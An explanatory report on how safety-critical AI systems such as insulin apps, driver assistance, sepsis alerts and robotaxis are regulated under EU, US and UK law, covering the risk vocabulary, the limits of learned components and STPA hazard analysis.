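# Governance requirements for AI in safety-critical and life-critical uses

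## What makes an AI system safety-critical

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. It is life-critical when death is the direct risk, as with a ventilator or the flight controls of an airliner. Nuclear reactors, railway signals, car brakes and radiation therapy machines are all safety-critical, and the industries that build them have spent decades working out how to keep them from hurting people, sometimes with very good results. For commercial jets in 2022, the fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights, according to the National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). At that rate, a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

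An AI system does part of its work with software that learned its behaviour from data, for example to find tumours in a scan or pedestrians in a camera image. Whether the system is safety-critical depends on its use. An image classifier that is harmless in a photo album becomes life-critical in a car that brakes on its output. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), drawing on long experience with critical software, argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that hazards lie in a system's environment, so it makes little sense to discuss the safety of a mechanism apart from its surroundings. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

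### Hazard, harm and risk

The field's shared vocabulary comes largely from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For an automated system, it helps to think of a hazard more concretely as a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place.

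A 2023 recall illustrates the terms "hazard" and "harm". Omnipod 5 is an automated insulin delivery system for people with type 1 diabetes, and its phone app calculates doses and sends them to the pump. *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reports that the app ignored the decimal point when a user typed it as the first character of a dose. As a result, ".2" became 2 units, and ".20" could become 20. The hazard was that the app held a dose 10 to 100 times larger than the user intended. The possible harm was severe hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood sugar that can kill. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, and the FDA knew of two injuries and no deaths.

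ISO/IEC's guide breaks the probability of harm into three parts, and the insulin case has all of them. The first is exposure to the hazard, which in this case is how often people type small doses without a leading zero. The second is the hazardous event, which is the delivery of the wrong dose. The third is the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm, which depended on the user spotting the wrong number on the calculator or the confirmation screen.

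Insulet, the maker, first wrote to customers asking them to check the displayed dose. A week later it released a corrected app, and soon afterwards it blocked the old one. ISO/IEC's order of priority puts design changes first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because users may not follow it. Some risk remains even with the corrected app, since a tired person can still type the wrong number and confirm it.

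The same terms apply to a car that steers and brakes itself while its driver supervises. The hazard is the car moving at speed towards something its cameras have not detected. No harm follows if the object is a plastic bag, or if the driver brakes in time. If it is a pedestrian and the driver has stopped paying attention, the likely harm is death. Exposure depends on how many miles the car covers in conditions such as fog and low sun.

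No maker can reduce either of these risks to zero. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that a society accepts in a given context. It advises against using "safe" as a descriptive label, and prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers tend to take the word as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

### Parts that break and functions that fall short

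Safety engineering developed around faults, meaning departures from the design. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* reports that faulty speaker wiring in certain Tandem t:slim X2 pumps can stop insulin delivery. The lost decimal point in the Omnipod app was also a fault, although nothing had worn out, because everyone agreed on what ".2" should mean and the code did something else. Once engineers had found the error, they could correct it and test the correction.

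Functional safety is the discipline that deals with faults. Engineers list the ways parts can fail, trace the consequences, and add spare parts, self-checks or automatic shutdowns. The general standard for electronic systems is IEC 61508, and road vehicles have their own version, ISO 26262. The required rigour rises with the stakes, on a scale of safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of level 1 and electronic flight controls as one of level 4.

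A system with no fault in it can still kill someone. Suppose that a car's camera works as specified and its software runs without error, but the car hits a pedestrian in fog because the image has too little contrast for the software to detect the person. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, addresses this problem, which it calls functional insufficiency. The insufficiency may lie in the specification, if it omits a situation that matters, or in performance, if the sensors and software cannot do what the situation requires. ISO 21448 excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers, so a car maker has to work through both.

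Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras, is a current American example of this problem. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviews nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In these crashes, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* adds that the person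 who died was a pedestrian and that the investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

NHTSA has not yet concluded that there is a defect. In its letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for a description of any poor-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. These questions are about the limits of a working system, which a search for broken parts would not reveal.

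The remedies also differ. A second, identical camera protects against the failure of the first but does very little about fog, which affects both. In fog, it can help to use a different kind of sensor, lower the speed, or narrow the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the maker intends the system to work.

### Why learned components fall short in this way

A programmer writes the rules for conventional software. In machine learning, an algorithm instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs match a large set of examples, such as street images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, or knows how to do so precisely. The method's main attraction is that it lets machines work in settings too varied for hand-written rules, but it also leaves safety engineers without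 the written rules they have always relied on.

A learned component never has a complete specification. As the National Academies put it, the data specify the correct behaviour, and nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to hope that the model behaves sensibly on inputs the examples don't cover. Sometimes it has learned the wrong pattern. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Inspecting a model rarely reveals which pattern it has learned, because its internal workings are hard to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby write that, in traditional practice, the proof that software meets its specification rests largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

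Average accuracy then hides the failures that matter most. Training drives down the total error over all the examples, so a model tends to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Some invented numbers show the effect. Say that one pedestrian encounter in 200 happens in dense fog, that the system misses half of the pedestrians there, and that it misses one in 1,000 everywhere else. The overall miss rate is the sum of each condition's share multiplied by its own miss rate:

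0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0035

The system detects more than 99.6% of pedestrians overall, but only about half of those in fog. If the maker sells the same car on a coast where one encounter in ten happens in fog, the miss rate rises to about 5% with no change to the software. Engineers call this change in conditions distribution shift. The National Academies report that it is a frequent problem in medicine when a hospital adopts an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital with a very different mix of patients.

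The committee also compares the error rates that the two engineering cultures accept. On ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent, while developers of conventional safety-critical software aim for failure rates below one in a billion. The National Academies consider the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose because the benchmark scores single images, whereas a car films the same pedestrian many times and can miss a few frames and still detect them. But this protection works only if the misses are independent, and in fog they are not, because whatever hides the pedestrian in one frame will probably hide them in the next. So the committee seems right to conclude that designers have to assume perception will sometimes be wrong and build the rest of the system to cope, for instance by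 making the car slow down when an object ahead is unclear.

A car can be designed not to drive in conditions it cannot handle, but it must recognise those conditions. A learned component that recognises fog will make mistakes of its own.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether it is the right system for its purpose. For the insulin app, typing ".2" and checking for a result of 0.2 units is verification. Watching real users, noticing that many leave out the zero, and concluding that the specification must deal with this is validation.

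Validation has a worse record than verification. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and that investigators have traced all such accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards. They give the example of the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. Learned components make both verification and validation harder. For example, a pedestrian detector can pass every test against its labelled images and still be unfit for the road because none of those images show fog.

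### Law, standard, guidance and principle

Many bodies tell makers what to do about these problems, but their documents differ greatly in legal force. A document's name doesn't reliably show whether it is binding. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are law, while ISO 26262, also called a standard, is voluntary and was written by expert consensus. Laws also rely on standards. EU product law sets out "essential requirements" in general terms and leaves much of the detail to European standards, and the National Academies point out that international standards often form the basis of national rules. A regulator's guidance explains how the agency reads the law. FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* opens with the usual statement that it represents the agency's "current thinking" and confers no rights on anyone.

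| Kind of rule | Who issues it | Example | If a maker ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, and agencies acting under powers from them | The EU AI Act; US motor vehicle safety standards | Fines, a forced recall or a ban on sale |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies such as ISO and IEC | ISO 26262 for faults in road vehicles | No penalty in itself, but the maker must show safety by another route; a law or contract can make the standard binding |
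| Regulator's guidance | The agency that enforces the law | FDA guidance on infusion pumps | No penalty in itself, but harder questions when the maker seeks approval |
| Ethical principle | Companies, professional bodies, governments and international organisations | "AI should be transparent and fair" | Criticism and loss of reputation, unless a law contains the same duty |

### The order of the work

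The maker of an AI system first finds out which rules apply, then sets the system's operating limits and turns them into safety requirements. It decides how safe the system must be, gathers evidence that the system reaches that level, and arranges for people to oversee it. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use, and seeks approval. Afterwards it must control changes and monitor the system in service, while the hospitals and fleet operators that use the system take on their own duties. These steps never run strictly in order, because a safeguard can introduce a new hazard. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay must go back and consider what happens when the suppression system fails.

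## Finding which rules apply and who must comply

A maker can find its legal duties in five steps. It states the system's intended purpose, finds the product law that covers that purpose, looks up the risk class, works out which company the law holds responsible, and lists that company's duties with their dates. Each step depends on the one before. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for the EU's AI Act, follows much the same order. It adds a check at the start for whether the software counts as an AI system, and one at the end for whether it was on the market before the rules began to apply.

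EU law shows the steps most fully, because the AI Act classifies AI systems in every sector. The United States and the United Kingdom have no such general law and rely mainly on separate laws for each type of product.

### Stating the intended purpose

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Medical device law in the EU, the UK and the US applies a similar test. As a result, two nearly identical programs can be regulated very differently. For example, a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments is office software, but it becomes a medical device if the maker retrains it on the same hospital records and sells it to predict which patients will deteriorate overnight.

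Makers go wrong in two main ways when they state a product's purpose. Some describe it so loosely ("supports clinical teams") that nobody can tell which class applies or what to test. Others write a narrow purpose in the manual but let sales staff promise more. Sales material also counts when determining the purpose, so a disclaimer in the manual does not cancel a broader claim in a brochure.

### Finding the product law and the risk class

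An AI system can become high-risk under the AI Act by two routes, and most systems that can injure people directly do so through product law. Annex I of the act lists EU laws on machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, vehicles, aircraft and other products. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, the system must be a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and that product must also require third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an outside testing organisation, called a notified body, checks that the product meets the legal requirements before sale.

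A component can count as a safety component either because it has a safety function or because its failure could be dangerous. A component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Commission gives the example of a camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person inside the robot's work cell. An AI system that tunes a household gas boiler for efficiency has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Lane assistance sold as a comfort feature is another example, because it can steer the car into a collision if it fails.

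The maker has a lot of control over the result of the first test because it writes the intended purpose. It has much less control over the second, which depends on how the product behaves, so a dangerous function stays in the class even if the maker calls it a convenience.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, has since clarified both tests. Its official text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The legislators considered the original definition unclear and thought it might cover harmless systems. The amended act excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It also excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

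For medical software, the third-party condition is nearly always met. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, and all of these classes require a notified body. Some other product laws let the manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has listed as a way to meet a particular law. According to the European Commission, this option does not change the risk class. Under the amendment, manufacturers can keep the option only if they also apply harmonised standards or official specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, manufacturers cannot use the option for high-risk AI.

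The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. Much of the list concerns people's rights, for instance in hiring, policing and border control, but two entries matter for physical safety. One covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The other covers systems that sort emergency calls, dispatch ambulances and fire engines, or triage emergency patients.

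A provider can still argue that a system on this list is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk and does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception. The provider must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the written reasoning.

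### Naming the responsible party

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market. A deployer, such as a hospital, uses the system under its own authority and has lighter duties. If a manufacturer sells a product such as a medical device under its own name, together with AI that serves as a safety component, it counts as the provider even if it bought the AI from someone else.

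A company or hospital can also unintentionally become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Under the amendment, it must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general-purpose AI seem likely to include such a clause.

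The provider must also have a written agreement with each supplier of models, tools or components for its system, setting out the information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The amendment added breaches of these duties to the infringements that can lead to fines.

### Listing the duties

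Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 17 requires a quality management system. The table illustrates how a maker might apply each article to software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Article | What the provider must do | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, and test against thresholds fixed beforehand | Analyse missed cases, late alerts, and false alarms so frequent that nurses ignore them |
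| 10, data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, with regard to the setting of use | Show that the data include the kinds of ward and patient that customers have |
| 11, technical documentation | Complete the documentation before sale and keep it current | Keep one file for both device law and the AI Act |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Store the time, inputs and software version behind each alert |
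| 13, information for deployers | Explain the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | Give the miss rate and the false alarm rate, and name the patients for whom the alert works less well |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Show the readings behind an alert and let staff dismiss it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Keep performance at an appropriate level, and resist errors and attacks | Warn staff when a missing laboratory result makes the score unreliable |
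| 17, quality management | Run written procedures for design, testing, data, changes and monitoring, and assign responsibility for them | Extend the quality system that device law already requires |

Article 10 addresses distribution shift by requiring the provider to consider the geographical and clinical setting when it chooses its data. A large dataset does not meet this requirement if it comes from hospitals unlike those where the system will be used.

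None of these articles sets a numerical threshold. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and Article 9 an "acceptable" residual risk, and the provider has to propose and defend the figures. The articles allow providers to include this work in the risk and quality management that product law already requires. Smaller companies can submit the technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

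### Dates, and systems already on the market

The original act would have applied the high-risk rules to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The standards, the national authorities and the Commission's own guidance were not ready. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the classification guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, and that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. The amendment delayed the rules by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products.

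| Date | What happens under the amended AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already covers them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under existing product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
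| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply, including older ones |

The treatment of older systems may matter as much as the new dates. The high-risk rules apply to a system sold before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. This test applies to the type and model, so lawfully selling a single unit before the date is enough. A company that sells one unit of a diagnostic system in July 2028 can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15, unless the system is intended for public authorities. Device law still applies to every copy. The rule has a practical basis, since a hospital should not lose a working device because of new paperwork. But it also rewards makers for rushing a product out before the deadline and then leaving its design alone,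 even where a redesign would make it safer.

### Which standards exist

A maker that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU has already listed two such standards under the Medical Device Regulation, EN ISO 14971 on risk management and EN ISO 13485 on quality management, but neither deals with the particular problems of learned components.

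The situation is much worse under the AI Act itself, where the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still writing the standards for Articles 9 to 17. One of the more advanced drafts, prEN 18286 on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. In July 2026, legislators still gave the "delayed availability of standards" as a reason for moving the dates. Under the amendment, the Commission must also request standards that cover the AI Act and product law together. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, can be useful preparation, but certification under it gives no presumption of conformity with the act.

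### Devices, machinery, vehicles and aircraft

Annex I of the AI Act has two parts. Section A covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and the act's requirements apply to them directly, alongside the product law. Almost none of the act applies directly to products in Section B, which include cars, aircraft and trains. An AI system in Section B, such as lane assistance, can still be classed as high-risk, but its maker's duties come from the law for that sector.

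The AI Act's high-risk requirements affect vehicles and aircraft less directly. The Commission must take them into account when it writes technical rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. The amendment extended this duty to more parts of the aviation regulation but did not change the existing aviation authorities or approval procedures. Taking the requirements into account is a weaker obligation than applying them, so how strict the rules are for an AI system in a cockpit will depend on what the Commission later writes.

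The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting. A maker of industrial robots should therefore end up with much the same duties as before, but in one law. If the Commission misses the date, the maker would have to follow only the general machinery rules.

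The official reasons for the move are possible overlaps between the two laws and the "specific nature" of the machinery sector. Medical device law overlaps with the AI Act at least as much, so these reasons don't explain why devices stayed where they were, and politics probably does. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), written by the device industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, on the day of the political agreement, attributes the industrial exemption to sustained pressure from Germany. MedTech Europe had wanted the same treatment and did not get it, so it is not neutral, but its account fits the result. The European Parliament had voted on 26 March to move devices as well, by a large majority according to Medical Device Network, but the final text replaced that position.

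Device makers got a smaller concession. If a Section A law gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit the matching duty in the AI Act, as long as overall protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will do so.

### The dispute over sector-only rules

The medical device industry objects to duplicated requirements. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples. Device law already requires the company to demonstrate clinical validity, manage safety over the product's life and monitor it after sale. The association argues that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check. It makes a similar point about glucose monitors, where the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device.

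On the other side, the amendment's recitals (the statements of reasons at the start of an EU law) list risks specific to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. They describe the AI Act's requirements as complementing product law. There is a good engineering case for this view, because a tumour detector and a pedestrian detector can both fail when trained on unrepresentative examples, and it is inefficient for each sector to discover this by itself. The Medical Device Regulation has no detailed provision on training data comparable to Article 10 of the AI Act.

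The industry's duplication argument seems overstated as a description of the law. A device maker follows the conformity assessment in device law, and the same notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it, so the AI Act adds no second procedure. The industry has a stronger case on capacity and timing. Notified bodies need an additional designation, the standards are late, and the guidelines on how to combine the two laws may arrive only a year before the rules apply. These problems are reasons to prepare well for the start, but they would not by themselves justify leaving the AI requirements out of the assessment.

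Section B also has drawbacks, because the requirements exist only once the Commission has written them into the sector's law, and each sector can end up with a different version. One commentator who favours handling AI within device law, quoted by Medical Device Network, still expects a "disorderly transition" before any benefits arrive.

The question is still open for devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a wider reform of device law, which the European Parliament (2025) summarises as an effort to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers. The proposal would also move devices to Section B. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that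 the full Parliament is due to vote in December. Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text. A device maker planning for 2028 should assume that both laws apply and organise its evidence to suit either arrangement.

### The United States

American law, like European law, defines a medical device by its intended purpose. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. The FDA assigns devices to classes I to III by risk, and the class largely determines the route of review.

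Congress created an important exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
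- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is the hardest for a learned component to meet, because even its developers may be unable to explain a particular output. FDA's guidance also treats alarms for time-critical conditions as devices, since a nurse with a few minutes to act cannot check the reasoning behind them. FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption in January 2026. It had previously held that software offering a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, fell outside the exemption. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. FDA can withdraw this enforcement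 policy more easily than Congress can change a statute.

The United States divides vehicle regulation between the federal government and the states. NHTSA sets the federal safety standards for vehicle design and equipment. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need NHTSA's approval before sale, but NHTSA investigates and can order recalls, as its inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance shows. The federal standards cover brakes, lights, crash protection and similar features, but none covers how well software drives. A robotaxi built on an ordinary car can therefore meet all of them. One without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, which federal law has long limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

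States control driver licensing, vehicle registration, insurance and traffic law, and have used these powers to regulate driverless cars. A state may not set its own standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard covers, but there is no federal standard for automated driving, which leaves states some room to set their own rules. California has one of the more demanding systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission must also authorise a company to carry passengers. Texas had no comparable permit until a 2025 law required state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. A company can therefore face quite different requirements in two states for the same car and software.

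### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. The regulations derive from older European directives and place much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where makers declare conformity themselves. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes. Its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, makes non-binding recommendations for a future framework.

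The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal scheme for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Where nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The act also requires safety principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

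Most of the scheme depends on secondary legislation. The government has aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, it announced that it would bring forward permits for small taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver to spring 2026.

### A hospital sepsis alert

Suppose a company sells software that reads patients' records and vital signs and alerts nurses when an adult on a ward is likely to develop sepsis. That description, with some detail about the patients and the time horizon, is the software's intended purpose. The purpose is clearly medical, so in the EU the Medical Device Regulation applies. A missed case can kill, so the software probably belongs in class IIb or III and needs assessment by a notified body. It is therefore high-risk under the AI Act by the product route. The company is the manufacturer under device law and the provider under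 the AI Act, and the hospital is the deployer. Device law applies now, and the AI Act's requirements apply from 2 August 2028.

If the company also sells the alert for deciding which patients an emergency department should see first, the alert may fall under the listed use of emergency triage, whose date is 2 December 2027. Under the amendment, such a system follows the assessment procedure in device law, but the amendment does not expressly specify which date applies. The company would be wise to work to the earlier date, or to leave triage out of the alert's purpose and sales material.

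In the United States, the alert is almost certainly a medical device. It warns of a time-critical medical problem, so it fails the exemption's fourth condition. If it analyses continuous signals from a bedside monitor, it also fails the first. In Great Britain, it must be registered with the MHRA, and its class depends on the specific claims made for it.

### A robotaxi

A robotaxi's intended purpose is to carry passengers without a human driver in a stated area and under stated conditions, so it already contains much of the operational design domain. In the EU, the relevant product law is vehicle type-approval, under which a national authority approves a design before sale. The EU has dedicated rules for fully automated vehicles, and UN Regulation No. 185 now covers automated driving systems internationally. The driving software is a safety component and is classified as high-risk, but vehicles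 are in Section B, so Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly. The type-approval holder is responsible for the design. Each country still decides whether and where such vehicles may run.

In California, the same company would certify that the car meets the federal standards, obtain its permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles and apply to the Public Utilities Commission before it charges for rides. In Great Britain, it would need authorisation for the vehicle, a licensed operator and a permit for the passenger service, once each part of the scheme is in force. If one company builds the car, another supplies the driving software and a third runs the fleet, they need to agree early on who will hold each approval.

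### A chatbot that a doctor consults

A doctor types a patient's symptoms and medicines into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a dose. The provider describes the chatbot as an assistant for writing, research and everyday questions, and makes no medical claims, so it is not a medical device under EU device law. It is also not high-risk under the AI Act by either route. The test based on the consequences of failure does not apply, because the chatbot is not a component of a regulated product. US law gives much the same result. FDA can consider evidence beyond the label when deciding what a maker intends, but the maker's knowledge that some doctors use a product this way does not by itself show that the maker intends that use.

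This is the weakest point in a system based on intended purpose. A wrong dose from the chatbot can do as much harm as one from the insulin app, whose maker had to comply fully with device law. The usual defence is that nobody can test a general tool for every possible use, and that the doctor remains responsible for the prescription. That is reasonable for occasional use, but it becomes harder to maintain as the use becomes routine and the provider knows about it.

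The answer changes once the provider makes a medical claim. If it sells a version "for clinicians" that recommends treatments, the software is probably a medical device in the EU and, with a notified body involved, also high-risk. In the United States, a text-only version that shows its sources to a doctor has a fair chance of qualifying for the clinical decision support exemption. It would not qualify if it also interpreted scans or heart traces, or if the provider offered it to patients.

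A hospital can make the same change itself. If it takes the general chatbot, adds instructions for recommending drug doses and gives it to staff as a prescribing assistant, it has set a new intended purpose and may have become the provider of a high-risk system. EU device law partially exempts hospitals that make devices for their own use, if they meet certain conditions. The hospital would also need information about the model that only the original company has, and that company's terms may exclude such uses.

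## Turning operating limits into safety requirements

Once a maker knows which rules apply, it has to write safety requirements. These are testable statements of what the system must do, or never do, under stated conditions to control a hazard. The maker describes the conditions in which the system will work, looks for hazards in those conditions, and derives constraints to prevent them. It then puts numbers on the constraints and assigns each one to a part of the system or a person.

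Some of the EU's legal requirements for driverless shuttle buses, for example, are numerical. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for driverless vehicles that operate in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. One rule specifies when such a vehicle must avoid hitting a car that cuts in front of it.

### Describing the operating conditions

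The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. But the vehicle must be able to recognise those conditions, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road. The manufacturer must also list every variable the system senses, with its working range and effect on the vehicle's behaviour.

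That list is a useful check on the ODD. "Good weather" is no use as a limit, because no sensor measures it. Suppose the shuttle's maker chooses the following limits:

| Operating limit | How anyone knows whether it holds |
|---|---|
| A mapped route of 6 km | Satellite positioning and the map |
| A speed of at most 60 km/h | Wheel speed sensors |
| Visibility of at least 100 m | The distance at which the sensors pick up known signposts on the route |
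| No snow or ice | A road temperature sensor, and a check by the operator before service |
| Passengers may stand | The shuttle cannot tell, so the maker assumes that someone is always standing |

The maker then lists what the shuttle could encounter on this route and how it should respond. The regulation's sample lists include cyclists, animals, fallen cargo and stray shopping trolleys. For a vehicle cutting in, the sample response is to yield, slow down, stop or follow. These entries don't yet specify how fast or how soon the shuttle must respond.

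For a medical system, the equivalent of the ODD is a description of the intended patients, users and setting, such as adults in intensive care with continuous blood pressure readings, under nurses trained on the device. *Functional requirements to mitigate the Risk of Harm to Patients* (García-Gómez, Blanes-Selva and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system designed for hospital inpatients that ends up in primary care. A patient can also leave the intended group during their stay, for instance by developing kidney failure, so a person or an automated monitor has to keep checking that the patient still fits the description.

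### Finding hazards with STPA

Bloomfield and Rushby consider good safety requirements extremely difficult to write, and hazard analysis harder still. The EU regulation requires the maker to work from possible hazards down to the design and from the design up to possible hazards. It names three suitable methods. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences of each failure. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if every part works as designed. STPA therefore suits learned components, which often perform inadequately without malfunctioning.

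Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps.

**Losses, hazards and constraints.** A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the shuttle, take one loss, L-1: death or injury. STPA counts a state of the system as a hazard if it will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Two hazards are enough for the example:

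- H-1: The shuttle is too close to another road user for its speed [L-1].
- H-2: The shuttle brakes or accelerates harder than standing passengers can withstand [L-1].

The labels in brackets link each hazard to its loss. The handbook warns against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and a team that starts from it will tend to overlook the others. It also advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard's description, since the description should define what unsafe means. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards usually means the team has gone into too much detail too early.

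The analyst derives each constraint by inverting a hazard. The shuttle must keep enough distance for its speed (SC-1), and it must not brake or accelerate harder than standing passengers can withstand (SC-2). Hard braking helps satisfy SC-1 but violates SC-2, a conflict that a list of component failures would probably not have revealed.

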